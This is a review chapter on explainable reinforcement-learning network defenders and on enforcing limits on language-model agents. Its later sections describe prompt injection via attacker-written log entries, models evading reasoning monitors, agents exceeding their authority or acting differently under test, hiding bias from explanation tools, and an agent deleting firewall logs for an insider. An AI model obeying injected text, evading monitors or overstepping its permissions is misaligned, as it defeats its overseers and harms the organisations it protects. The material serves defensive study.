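Rieder and colleagues tested the method on a slippery grid, a simulated motorway and an aircraft that had to stay near the centre line while taxiing. The table lists the number of entries in each shield and nodes in each tree, with an average for the second level.

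| Task | Shield table | Single tree | Level 1 | Level 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing, first version | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |

In the largest task, an operator needs about 102 nodes to understand one case, compared with 555 for the single tree. In the easiest motorway tasks, the hierarchy doesn't reduce the number of nodes needed. Each risky leaf of the first tree has its own second-level tree, so all the trees together may be larger than the single one.

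The first-level tree classifies every state in the model correctly, so it describes the shield's risk categories exactly. Its size depends partly on the tests that people supply, such as the distance to the nearest car. For a computer network, a useful test might be the number of links between the nearest compromised machine and the database. Rieder and colleagues haven't yet tested whether people understand these trees. The trees also don't show why the agent chose one permitted action over another.

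### What readability costs

The studies by Bastani and colleagues and by Dmitruka and Freivalds allow direct comparisons between a network and the tree copied from it. In the last column, a reader is assumed to spend ten seconds on each node.

| Task | Network's score | Tree's score | Nodes | Time to read |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simplified Pong | 250 | 250 | 31 | 5 minutes |
| Power grid | 4,530 | 5,584 | 199 | 33 minutes |
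| Atari Pong | 21 | 21 | 769 | 2 hours |
| Half-cheetah, a running robot | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 | 27 hours |

The largest loss is about 4 per cent, for a tree that few people would read in full. The power-grid tree outperformed its teacher, but Dmitruka and Freivalds acknowledge that the teacher was not fully trained. The tree also learned only from states where the grid was under stress, which probably helped. Its good average score didn't make it safe, because in one test it briefly overloaded a line by more than 20 per cent.

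The evidence for network defence is weaker. Kiely and colleagues report that entries without deep reinforcement learning did worse than the winning design in the CAGE 2 competition. Wolk and colleagues report that the organisers' basic PPO agent clearly beat the restore-only rule, but that rule is too crude to show how well a carefully designed decision tree could do.

A fairer test would copy a leading CAGE 2 defender into decision trees of different sizes and report the score of each. An owner could then decide whether, for example, two extra points justify another hundred nodes. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) similarly removes branches step by step and measures the reward after each cut.

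### When the attacker has a copy

Cryptographers have long accepted that an attacker may learn the rules a system follows. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the equipment, so that only the key has to stay secret. A leaked key is easy to change, but replacing the whole design is slow and expensive.

The four-line defender has no key. An attacker who reads it and has automated tools could regain root access to an enterprise server at every step. Following line 1, the defender would then use every action on that server while the attacker spread unopposed through the user machines. The owner can spot this weakness by reading the same four lines, and could add a rule that calls a person after the third restore of any server.

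Rudin doubts that secrecy prevents gaming. She argues that a system people can game was probably badly designed, since improving a credit score, for example, should require becoming more creditworthy. Her argument holds for part of the four-line policy, because an intruder who avoids line 1 by staying off the servers is doing what the owner wants. But the intruder can also avoid the line by taking a server without triggering an alert, and publishing the rule does not prevent that.

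Opacity provides limited protection as well. The defender that won the competition relies on neural networks, but the staged attackers still disrupted the operational server in 66 per cent of steps against it, without any new abilities. They learned by playing against it for up to 1.25 million steps. An intruder could hardly practise this much on a live network unnoticed, so secrecy does help against attackers who have no copy of the defender.

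An owner can get some of the benefit of a key by keeping changeable details secret, such as the locations of decoys and, as with the airport patrols, the next random draw. If these leak, the owner can move the decoys and draw again without redesigning the policy.

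## Explanations given after the decision

If no readable policy performs well enough, an owner can keep an opaque one and use separate software to explain its decisions. These post-hoc explanations don't change the agent's behaviour, so the owner can add them to an agent already in use, but someone has to check whether they are true.

### Four kinds of explanation

An analyst who finds that an agent has isolated a laptop could ask several different questions about it.

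| Method | Question | Possible answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature attribution | How much did each input contribute to this decision? | The exploit alert contributed about twice as much as the scan alert |
| Saliency map | Which parts of the input affect the output most when they change? | The digits for this laptop and the nearest server |
| Counterfactual | What would have led the agent to act differently? | Without the exploit alert, it would have left the laptop alone |
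| Policy summary | How does the agent behave when its choices matter most? | A few recorded moments in which a wrong action would have been costly |

SHAP, a common attribution tool, uses Shapley values, which game theorists devised to share a team's winnings fairly among its members. Suppose the agent's probability of isolating the laptop depends on two alerts:

| Alerts present | Probability of isolation |
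| --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Scan only | 0.20 |
| Exploit only | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.90 |

Both alerts are present. The scan alert adds 0.10 if we count it first, but 0.40 if we count it after the exploit alert. The Shapley value averages the two orders:

scan = ½(0.20 − 0.10) + ½(0.90 − 0.50) = 0.25

exploit = ½(0.50 − 0.10) + ½(0.90 − 0.20) = 0.55.

Together they account for the full 0.80 rise. A CAGE 2 defender has too many input combinations to try them all, so software usually has to estimate the values.

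The figure of 0.25 is easy to misread as the effect of removing the scan alert. Removing it would lower the probability by 0.40, because the exploit alert would still be there. A counterfactual shows directly how removing an alert would change the decision. If the agent isolates the laptop whenever the probability exceeds 0.4, it would still do so without the scan alert, when the probability is 0.50, but not without the exploit alert, when it is 0.20. An analyst can use this to check the agent's logic, but it can also show an intruder which alert to suppress.

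In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) offer counterfactuals for alerts from drone networks. They treat these counterfactuals as evidence about the detector and warn against reading them as advice, since many of the inputs are measurements of network traffic. Their software keeps the altered values within the range of the training data.

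Saliency maps come from image recognition. One method blurs each small region of a picture in turn and colours it by how much the output changes. Policy summaries cover more than one decision. HIGHLIGHTS, which Shefin, Rahman and colleagues (2025) describe in *xSRL*, picks out states where the choice of action greatly affects the agent's future reward. It resembles VIPER's weighting in this respect. If the agent wrongly estimates that every action in a situation is equally good, the summary may leave that situation out, even when it is one an operator most needs to see.

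### Explained attackers and defenders

Researchers have explained the decisions of network defenders only in simulation. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026) reports that no defender in production is known to have learned its response policy by reinforcement learning.

An early example, presented in 2022, is *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*. Foley and colleagues used ablation, removing one kind of information at a time from their CAGE 2 defenders and measuring the effect on the score. Without information about the attacker's access to machines, the defender trained against Meander averaged −781, close to the −972 that Wolk and colleagues reported for doing nothing. Without information about scans, it averaged −44.7, about two and a half times worse than normal.

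SHAP also ranked access first and scans second for every defender. In the ablation, though, removing scans lowered the score of one of the B-line defenders more than removing access did. The two methods can disagree because ablation measures the effect on a whole episode's score, while SHAP measures the effect on individual outputs.

Foley and colleagues conclude that the defenders are aware of the need to remove attackers. This goes further than the evidence, because a simple rule that restores any machine with certain digits set would depend on access just as heavily. The results do show that the defenders respond to signs of intrusion, which eases the concern that they earn their scores in some unrelated way.

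The same researchers got more practical use out of explaining the attackers. They drew graphs of each attacker's moves and found that the opening moves were enough to tell Meander from B-line. This led to a one-line test that identifies the attacker as Meander if it scans two different machines within four steps. The test identified both attackers correctly in all 1,000 episodes. After the same four steps, an earlier learned selector recognised B-line 77 per cent of the time and never recognised Meander.

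In *Unveiling the Black Box*, Goel, Moore and colleagues (2025) explain the behaviour of attacking agents while they are still learning. They trained agents in CyberBattleSim, Microsoft's simulator, on networks of 12 to 500 machines, and tracked which action had the highest average estimate of future reward. On the networks of 22 and 100 machines, the agent came to favour cracking a password vault. On the 500-machine network, it favoured probing Windows machines, which Goel and colleagues interpret as a strategy of exploring before attacking.

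That interpretation is plausible but needs a further test. The averages cover the states the agent visited, so the ranking could also change if the agent spent more time in some states and less in others. The researchers could alter the value of probing in the simulator and check whether the agent's behaviour changes as their explanation predicts.

Some of their measurements also depend on the threshold they choose. They divide attacks into an early and a late phase according to the share of machines the attacker holds. On the largest network, average reward was higher in the late phase by about 328 points with the threshold at 30 per cent, 225 at 50 per cent and 117 at 70 per cent. The direction was the same each time, but the size of the difference depended partly on the threshold.

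The method has already been useful to developers. Many training programs replay surprising experiences more often to speed up learning. Goel and colleagues found that this could make learning worse on large networks, and their measurements helped them trace the problem. They haven't yet tested whether the explanations help security practitioners.

### Finding and repairing weaknesses with xSRL

Shefin and colleagues designed xSRL for agents that have both a task and a safety constraint. It trains one estimator to predict a finished policy's future reward and another, Q_risk, to predict the future cost of its safety violations. xSRL then groups similar states into the nodes of a graph, draws the agent's actions as arrows between them, and labels each node with its average reward and risk. It doesn't need access to the policy's internal structure.

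The researchers tested it on simulated navigation, where an agent has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. They collected 500 episodes and marked a state s as critical if the policy chose an action a there with

Q_risk(s, a) > ε

where ε is a risk threshold. They then made the agent take harmful actions in those states, using a second policy trained to cause violations. At an attack rate of 50 per cent, the agent's safety score fell by about 72 per cent. Harmful actions would do some damage at almost any moment, so a comparison with randomly timed attacks would give a better idea of how much the graph helped.

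To repair the agent, they added a shield that replaces any action above a risk threshold with one from a separate safety policy. This greatly improved safety without retraining the original policy. But the shield relies on a learned estimate of risk, so it lacks the guarantees of a shield computed from a model and a rule. An owner would also have to protect the graph like any other report of unfixed vulnerabilities, because an intruder could use it to find the same weak points.

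The graphs were not very accurate. They predicted 63 per cent of the agent's actions in calm conditions and 43 per cent under attack, but only 32 to 34 per cent for agents with a safety mechanism, which are the ones an owner would want to install. The paper claims an error of less than 33.5 per cent in estimating risk, but the error was that low for only one of the five agents; for the others, it was 43 to 63 per cent.

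In a study, 270 students and online volunteers watched videos of the agents and answered questions about what an agent would do, why, and whether it would succeed.

| Explanation shown | Correct answers, unprotected agents | Correct answers, protected agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward and risk estimates only | 48% | 69% |
| Graph only | 60% | 74% |
| Graph with estimates (xSRL) | 60% | 77% |

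Most of the benefit came from the graph, and adding the estimates made little difference. When participants had to pick the safer of two agents, they sometimes did worse with the full xSRL explanation than with the graph alone. In one comparison, 83 per cent chose correctly with the graph and 70 per cent with xSRL. Each group had 30 people, so the gap is only four people, which is too small to show which explanation is better.

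### Testing whether an explanation is true

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what actually determined the decision. The graph's success rate at predicting actions is one way to measure it. For feature attribution, Nguyen and colleagues use a deletion test. They replace the k most important features with values drawn from the training data and calculate

Δ_k = original probability − average probability after replacement.

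They repeat this for k from 1 to 5 and average the results. If a detector's confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.60, 0.45, 0.40, 0.38 and 0.37, the average drop is 0.46. If replacing randomly chosen features gives an average drop of only 0.05, the explanation probably identifies inputs that matter.

Testing an explanation by replacing the features it names can mislead when features carry the same information. Suppose two alerts always occur together and the detector can use either one. Replacing the first barely changes the output because the second is still there, so an explanation that names the first would score badly even if the detector used it. An explanation can also be faithful when the decision is wrong. If an agent isolates a server because of an alert triggered by the nightly backup, an explanation that names the alert is faithful, but the agent should not have isolated the server.

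Claims about an agent's strategy need a different kind of test. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined 46 claims that researchers had based on saliency maps of game-playing agents. Forty explained the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues tested a popular claim about Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Skilled agents often make a tunnel through the wall and send the ball behind it. Saliency maps highlighted the tunnel, which suggested that agents had learned to aim for tunnels. When Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways, the highlighted area should have moved with them. Instead, the highlighting became weaker or stronger depending on where the tunnel was.

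In Amidar, a maze game, the saliency maps highlighted the displayed score. Atrey and colleagues tried freezing the score, making it count down, resetting it and replacing it with random numbers. These changes harmed the agent's play to different degrees, but the maps looked much the same each time. A third claim, that the agent watches enemies more closely as they approach, also failed. They recommend using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses, then testing each one by changing the game.

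A network defender could face a similar test. If an explanation cites signs of an exploit as the reason the defender restored a machine, the defender should respond the same way to the same exploit on a similar machine. Scores fell sharply when Wolk and colleagues swapped machines, which suggests that some trained defenders would fail this test.

Some more recent studies, including those of Shefin and Nguyen and their colleagues, do measure faithfulness. Goel and colleagues instead judge their explanations mainly by whether they reveal recognisable patterns in learning, so those explanations could still have the problem that Atrey and colleagues found.

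### Attacks on explanations

SHAP and LIME, another attribution tool, give a model many altered inputs and record its outputs. In 2020 Slack and colleagues showed how to hide a model's bias from these tools. The model detects the altered inputs and applies a harmless rule to them, while applying a biased rule to real cases. Goel and colleagues also note that people can manipulate such explanation methods to produce misleading results.

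A dishonest supplier could hide a security hole in the same way, for example in a detector that ignores all traffic from one address. The software that explains verdicts mixes values from different records, producing combinations that rarely occur on a real network. The detector is built to identify these combinations and apply its ordinary rule to them, so the address seems to have no influence. A deletion test might miss the problem too, because it also mixes values. Replaying a complete, realistic attack from that address would be a better test.

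An attacker may be able to influence an explanation without altering the detector. Attackers can often add unused code to a malicious program without changing what it does, and might choose code that makes the explanation emphasise harmless features. Network traffic has to follow protocols, which limits such changes, but an attacker can still vary its timing and volume. An analyst who relied on the explanation could then have an apparently good reason to dismiss a real attack.

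Honest explanations can leak information as well. If a counterfactual reveals that an agent responded to 20 failed logins an hour but would have ignored 14, an intruder who sees it can stay at 14. This is a reason to restrict access to explanations and record who requests them.

### Trust and correct decisions

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, warns that opaque systems lead analysts to trust them either too much or too little. More trust is therefore not always better. Ideally, analysts would accept the system's correct verdicts and reject its wrong ones. A study can measure whether they do only if it includes wrong verdicts.

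Nguyen and colleagues asked 57 people with some experience of AI to audit 20 alerts from a drone network. The detector was right about 14 of the alerts and wrong about six. One group saw only the detector's verdict. Another also had a dashboard with attributions, counterfactuals and a tool for trying out changes. The third could ask a language model about the same evidence. Participants gave an answer before and after using their interface.

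| Measure | Verdict only | Dashboard | Conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Agreement with the detector | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Changed a wrong answer when the detector was right | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept a right answer when the detector was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Both kinds of explanation improved accuracy, but only to slightly above the 70 per cent that people would have scored by accepting every verdict.

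If participants either accepted or rejected each verdict, the averages imply that people who saw only the verdict accepted about 10.6 of the 14 correct verdicts and 4.2 of the 6 wrong ones. With the dashboard, people accepted 13 correct verdicts and 4.2 wrong ones. With the conversation, they accepted 13 correct verdicts and 4.8 wrong ones. The explanations made people more willing to accept correct verdicts but no better at rejecting wrong ones. The last row of the table makes the dashboard look worse than this estimate does, but that row is based on very few cases per person.

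Wrong verdicts matter especially to a security team, because an intruder who can fool the detector will try to cause them. On this estimate, the conversation group rejected 20 per cent of wrong verdicts, while people given no explanation rejected 30 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent answers may have discouraged people from checking the evidence. The difference would not have shown in participants' ratings of their own trust, which were almost identical for the dashboard (4.20) and the conversation (4.23).

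In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) tested 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a security background. Each participant classified 16 simulated alerts, four with each style of explanation.

| Explanation | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Reported workload, out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence level | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 |
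| Short written reason | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 |
| Confidence level, with reason on request | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 |

Counterfactuals improved accuracy compared with written reasons, but took more time and effort. The difference in accuracy between the last two rows was not statistically significant, although the combined style took significantly less effort than counterfactuals alone. Every participant always had an explanation, so the study can't show whether an explanation is better than none. Rajhans describes the results as preliminary because the sample was small. Rajhans also works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software.

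Rajhans reports that the combined style had the best "trust calibration", but that score comes from a trust questionnaire, which can't distinguish people who trust the system only when it is right from people who always trust it. The observation that novices sometimes accepted written reasons uncritically is more informative and fits what Nguyen and colleagues found about conversation.

One way to reduce over-reliance is to show evidence without recommending an answer. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) presents an assistant that suggests which information to examine for each alert and uses SHAP to show evidence for and against each type of attack. With its help, 13 people who were not security analysts improved their accuracy by 21.1 per cent and took 24 per cent less time. The study compared work with and without the assistant, so the improvement may have come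 from the choice of information rather than the explanations.

Another option is to make people commit to an answer before they see the system's. Singh and colleagues warn that such delays can instead lead experienced analysts to rely on the system too little. Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) point out in *Too Much to Trust?* that the right amount and format of explanation is also harder to find when decisions are urgent. According to the survey of alert screening, explanation tools often work poorly with analysts' other software, use terms that don't match security concepts, and slow down live investigations.

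An owner only needs to answer these questions for their own team. They can slip alerts with known answers into the normal queue, including some that the system gets wrong, and count how often analysts accept its correct and incorrect verdicts. A new style of explanation is worth keeping if it leads analysts to accept more of the correct verdicts without accepting more of the incorrect ones.

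## Language-model agents: written reasoning and enforced limits

An agent built on a language model writes out its reasoning as it works, so analysts don't need separate software to get an explanation. They still have to find out whether the agent acted for the reasons it wrote. The agent's owner also has to decide which of its requests other software should carry out.

### From alert to action

*PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) traces one alert from start to finish on a simulated company network. A monitoring tool flagged a web server as suspicious. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, searched the server's telemetry (its record of processes and connections) and found two connections to the same outside address. One carried ordinary monitoring data, and the other came from a process that kept contacting the address on a different port. The agent concluded that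 an intruder was controlling the server through the second connection and asked for a block on that address and port. The block confined the intruder to the first machine. A fixed rule based only on the address would have either cut off the monitoring or missed the intruder.

The model only produces text. The software around it checks that text for requests to use a tool, such as a database search, runs them, and adds the results to what the model reads next. This repeats until the model gives a final answer. A CAGE 2 defender picks from 145 numbered actions, but a language-model agent can write any command its tools accept, so the harm it can do depends mainly on which tools it has.

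### Evidence that may contain instructions

Attackers choose much of the text that their activity leaves in a system's logs, including the usernames they enter and the web addresses they request. An analyst would see a strange username as evidence of an attempted break-in, but a language model reads it alongside its own instructions and may obey it if it looks like an instruction. This kind of attack, called prompt injection, takes the attacker almost no effort because the system logs every attempt automatically.

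Deleting all suspicious text would also delete evidence. An attempted injection is a strong sign of an attack, since ordinary customers have no reason to send instructions to a security tool. A filter that detects an injection attempt should keep the text away from the model and raise an alert.

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested how often injection works. They gave artificial log entries to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and asked it to classify or summarise them or recommend a response. Each of the 48 test conditions included 120 malicious entries, each with an added message to the model. An injection counted as successful if the model called the entry harmless, omitted or downplayed the attack, or advised doing nothing.

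With no defence, injections succeeded 26.6 per cent of the time on average. Labelling every field as untrusted data reduced this to 17.3 per cent. Adding a filter for suspicious phrases reduced it further, to 13.2 per cent. Replacing the filter with a limit of a few fixed answers reduced it to 11.8 per cent. Summaries were the easiest output to corrupt, probably because a summary can mislead by leaving something out.

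An intrusion usually leaves several log entries, which should help the defender, but less so when the attacker writes them all. A message that fools the model once will probably fool it again, so the entries' chances of success aren't independent. If they were, and each entry had an 11.8 per cent chance, the chance that five entries would all fool the model would be about 1 in 44,000. The 11.8 per cent figure is also an average that includes messages that almost never worked, which an attacker would soon stop using.

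Newer models may do better. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as significantly more robust to prompt injection than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Pandey and Bhujang tested one older model and used no real traffic, so their percentages are weak evidence about current products. Their practical advice should stay useful for longer. They recommend that a model cite the specific fields that support any "harmless" verdict and never advise inaction on an alert without evidence that software can check.

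### How much the written reasoning reveals

A model's step-by-step reasoning, often called its chain of thought, may not faithfully explain how the model reached its answer. Researchers test this by adding a hint to a question. If the model switches its answer to match the hint, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

In a 2025 test of this kind, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 multiple-choice questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models. Larger models were not consistently more faithful.

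These figures depend heavily on the method. The average was 69.7 per cent when one language model judged the reasoning, but 82.6 per cent when keyword matching was combined with three other judges. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, almost twice its earlier figure. Young suggests this may be because the new hints were more explicit, the model had changed, or the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. Models also failed to mention some kinds of hint much more often than others, so an average can make a model look safer than it is against a particular kind of influence.

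If an attacker's message changes an agent's verdict and the agent doesn't mention the message, the analyst sees an ordinary-looking argument for closing the alert. Even at the better average acknowledgement rate, 69.7 per cent, this would happen in about three in ten successful injections. That rate comes from quiz questions, so the rate for security alerts could be quite different. The agent's owner can measure it by running each alert through the agent with and without a planted message and checking how often the reasoning mentions the message when the verdict changes.

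The final answer is an even poorer guide than the reasoning text. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5 per cent of their reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. A company that stores only an agent's final answers would therefore lose much of the useful evidence.

Reasoning can still help an overseer even if it is incomplete. An agent might give a poor account of why it chose a server but mention that it is about to delete the logs, which is enough for a monitor to stop it. Researchers use the term monitorability for how well someone can detect misbehaviour by reading an agent's reasoning.

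OpenAI reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation, which calls the decrease "substantial". Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. In some tests, it avoided detection by OpenAI's monitors.

The findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, so they don't show that the model normally hides its intentions. OpenAI also found that Astra broke security restrictions less often than its predecessor. However, an attacker might give the model the same instruction to evade monitoring. And when misbehaviour is rarer, security analysts get fewer chances to learn what it looks like.

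Several outside researchers worry more about the precedent. They fear that other companies will follow OpenAI and go further, until people can't read models' reasoning at all (Fortune, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to check a model's behaviour beyond reading its reasoning.

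### Limits learned in training

Developers also try to build limits into the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model to predict their preferences and use its predictions as the reward. If one score covers both helpfulness and harm, a very helpful answer can score well despite some harm.

Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, scores the two separately. People say which answer is more helpful and, as a separate question, which is more harmful. One model learns a reward R from the first set of judgements, and another learns a cost C from the second. In its simplest form, training then aims to

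maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ 0

where x is the request, y is the answer, and a positive cost marks a harmful answer. A Lagrange multiplier joins the two scores, as it did for the budget on outages.

A limit on the average has the same weakness here as it did for outages, because excessive caution on one request can offset harm on another. In 2024 Peng and colleagues proposed penalising violations on each request separately to prevent this. In 2025 Chittepu and colleagues proposed training against a pessimistic estimate of harm, then accepting the model only if it passes a statistical safety test. Such a test gives useful evidence about requests similar to those tested, but an attacker can send different ones.

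An agent that usually behaves well can still fail. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1 of every 10,000 actions and takes 5,000 actions a day. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one violation in a day is about 39 per cent. In OpenAI's 2026 tests of realistic browsing and office work, agents still exceeded their authority, for example by taking excessive access, though Astra was significantly less likely to do so than GPT-5.6 Sol. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may behave differently when they are being tested, which makes a low failure rate in tests less reassuring.

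In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) go further and treat the model itself as the attacker. They argue that adjusting a model's parameters can't guarantee that it will never take a forbidden action, and that under attack some such action will always be possible. The second claim is too strong, because failing to prove that a model is safe doesn't prove that it is unsafe. But an owner who needs a guarantee still has to get it from something other than the model's training.

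### Fixed checks on the agent's report

PocketAgents puts a checkpoint between the agent's conclusion and the network. Each agent consists of three files. The manifest lists the actions it may request and limits how much data it can search, the prompt describes how to investigate, and the context file records local facts such as which addresses belong to the company. An alert then leads to an action in five steps:

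1. Software matches the alert to a suitable agent.
2. The agent searches the telemetry, within its limits, and can't change anything.
3. It submits a final report with fixed fields, including the target and whether it has confirmed an attack.
4. Ordinary software checks that the report is complete and that the manifest allows the requested action.
5. If both checks pass and the agent has confirmed an attack, the software carries out the action and records it.

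The design also requires a check that the target appears in the data the agent saw. The version that Barbieri and colleagues tested did this check only after each run, so it couldn't stop the agent from blocking an unrelated machine.

They ran 18 trials against a simulated attack modelled on the DarkSide ransomware group. Half used an agent that looked for an intruder's control channel, and half used one that looked for data theft. Each agent could request only one action, a network block.

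| Model | Blocked the attack | Submitted no valid report | Decided not to block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 | 3 | 1 |

All 13 blocks hit the right target, between 26 and 76 seconds after the agent started work, and no files left the network. In the other five trials, the attacker took over seven machines and stole four files.

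Four of those five losses came from the checkpoint working as designed. In one, the agent submitted eight well-formed reports during its investigation but left the report out of its final answer, so the software did nothing. Barbieri and colleagues defend ignoring the earlier reports because the agent might have had good reason to abandon their conclusions. But doing nothing lets the intruder continue. Asking the agent to resubmit, or calling an analyst after an invalid report, would keep the checkpoint strict without letting a formatting mistake decide the outcome.

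The trials included no attack-free periods, so they can't show how often the agents would block innocent traffic. They also didn't test prompt injection. The model providers rejected the requests in half of the 36 planned runs because of outdated model names or an unsupported setting. Excluding these runs makes sense in a study of agents' decisions, but a system's owner would have to count them because an agent that never starts can't stop an attack.

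### Checking each action with a solver

A list of permitted actions doesn't prevent an agent from combining them harmfully. Wu and colleagues address this with proof-constrained action. The agent has to state each action in a fixed format, which ordinary software translates into a logical formula. A solver then checks whether

current state ∧ proposed action ∧ safety rules

can all be true together, where ∧ means "and". If they can't, the software blocks the action.

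One of their examples limits an agent's transfers to a total of 500. If the agent tries to send 200 three times, the solver allows the first two transfers but blocks the third, which would bring the total to 600. A checker that looked at each transfer alone would allow all three. The same method could limit an agent to isolating five machines an hour.

Rules can also depend on what the agent has already done. In a second test, any session in which the agent read confidential data was marked and could no longer connect to the public internet. The agent obtained the data on its sixth move, but every later attempt to send it out failed.

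The proof starts with the system in a state that satisfies the rules. A permitted action leads to another such state, and a blocked action changes nothing, so the rules hold after any number of steps. The proof is valid only if the translation matches what the action does, the agent cannot change the rules or the recorded state, and every action goes through the solver.

The recorded state also has to be complete. The solver approves an action if it can find any consistent way to fill in missing facts. Suppose a rule forbids restoring important servers, but the records don't include whether a particular server is important. The solver can fill in that it isn't and approve the restore. A safer check is whether the action would break a rule for at least one possible value of the missing fact.

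A larger problem for network defence is that the proof assumes only the agent changes the state. In the two-host network from earlier, suppose the intruder holds host A and the agent proposes to wait. Server S is still clean, so waiting breaks no rule and the solver allows it. The intruder then takes S. A shield would have forbidden waiting because it accounts for the intruder's possible next moves. Proof-constrained action is therefore better suited to rules about the agent's actions than to rules about what the intruder must never achieve.

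Wu and colleagues present their experiments as illustrations. In the transfer task, the solver made the right decision every time with all five models that produced usable results. A checker that examined each action separately was right half the time with four of those models. A language model acting as judge was right in 43 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The solver took 0.44 milliseconds per decision and the judge about 15 seconds, but the solver's figure excludes the time the agent takes to write its request.

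### A second model as judge

Many rules are hard to write as formulas. For example, applying the rule "Don't share confidential information with people who don't need it" requires judging which information is confidential and who needs it. *SHIELDAGENT* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses a second agent to make such judgements.

ShieldAgent first uses a language model to turn policy documents into logical rules, and groups them by the actions they affect. When the working agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent finds the relevant rules and works out which of their conditions hold, for example whether the user gave consent. It then runs code to check each rule. Because some rules may be inaccurate or less important than others, each has a learned weight. ShieldAgent calculates a probability for the situation with the action and one without it, and permits the action if

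P(with action) − P(without action) ≥ ε

where the owner chooses the threshold ε. A broken rule counts against an action but doesn't always block it, because other rules can outweigh it.

Chen and colleagues tested the system on agents that use websites for tasks such as shopping and managing software projects. It classified about 91 per cent of cases correctly, wrongly flagged 4.8 per cent of safe ones, and identified 90.1 per cent of the broken rules. It took more than 30 seconds per case, which might be too slow during an attack.

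ShieldAgent had a more modest effect on a working agent. On a site for managing software projects, the agent followed the policies in 22.8 per cent of completed tasks without ShieldAgent and 50.7 per cent with it. This was the largest improvement on any of the six sites, but almost half of the completed tasks still broke a policy.

None of these tests involved network defence. The attacks targeted the working agent, so the results don't show how the judge would respond to a message written to mislead it. If both models read the same logs, one planted message might fool both.

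### Permitted but wrong

The three methods offer quite different assurances.

| Method | What the owner can rely on | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PocketAgents | The software carries out only listed actions, and only after a complete report | The agent picks the wrong target or fails to act |
| Proof-constrained action | No permitted action breaks a written rule, if the translation and recorded state are correct | The rules leave something out, or the intruder causes the harm |
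| ShieldAgent | The judge catches many violations, including some that are hard to define exactly | The judge misses a violation or stops a safe action |

These checks can also all approve the same mistake. Suppose an intruder copies stolen files to the cloud service a company uses for its backups, and the agent asks to block the service. Blocking is on the agent's list of allowed actions, no rule mentions backups, and a judge can verify that data is leaving. The block stops the theft but also stops every backup until somebody notices.

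A rule about backups would help only in this case. Making blocks expire after, say, 15 minutes unless a person renews them would also limit the damage from mistakes that nobody predicted. Barbieri and colleagues acknowledge that PocketAgents doesn't yet support time limits, exceptions for certain machines or a second approval for shared ones.

### The joint guidance of May 2026

On 1 May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate published guidance on agentic AI jointly with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. One of its examples is an agent that installs security updates and has permission to change files almost anywhere in the organisation. A malicious insider who isn't one of the IT staff with special privileges asks it to install an update on every device and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, destroying records that investigators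 might need.

A manifest that listed updates but not log deletion would have stopped the second action. But if IT staff sometimes need the agent to tidy logs, the manifest has to list deletion, and the check must also depend on who is asking. Otherwise, anyone who can talk to the agent can use its permissions. In another example, an agent told to keep a system running disables security updates because they require restarts. This resembles the earlier defender that locks every account.

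The agencies advise organisations to keep agents to low-risk tasks, give them little access at first and expand it gradually. They also recommend limits that agents can't override and a second agent to check new tasks against policy, so their advice allows both fixed checks and judges. They say agents should have no write access to logs, and requests to delete logs should wait for a person's approval.

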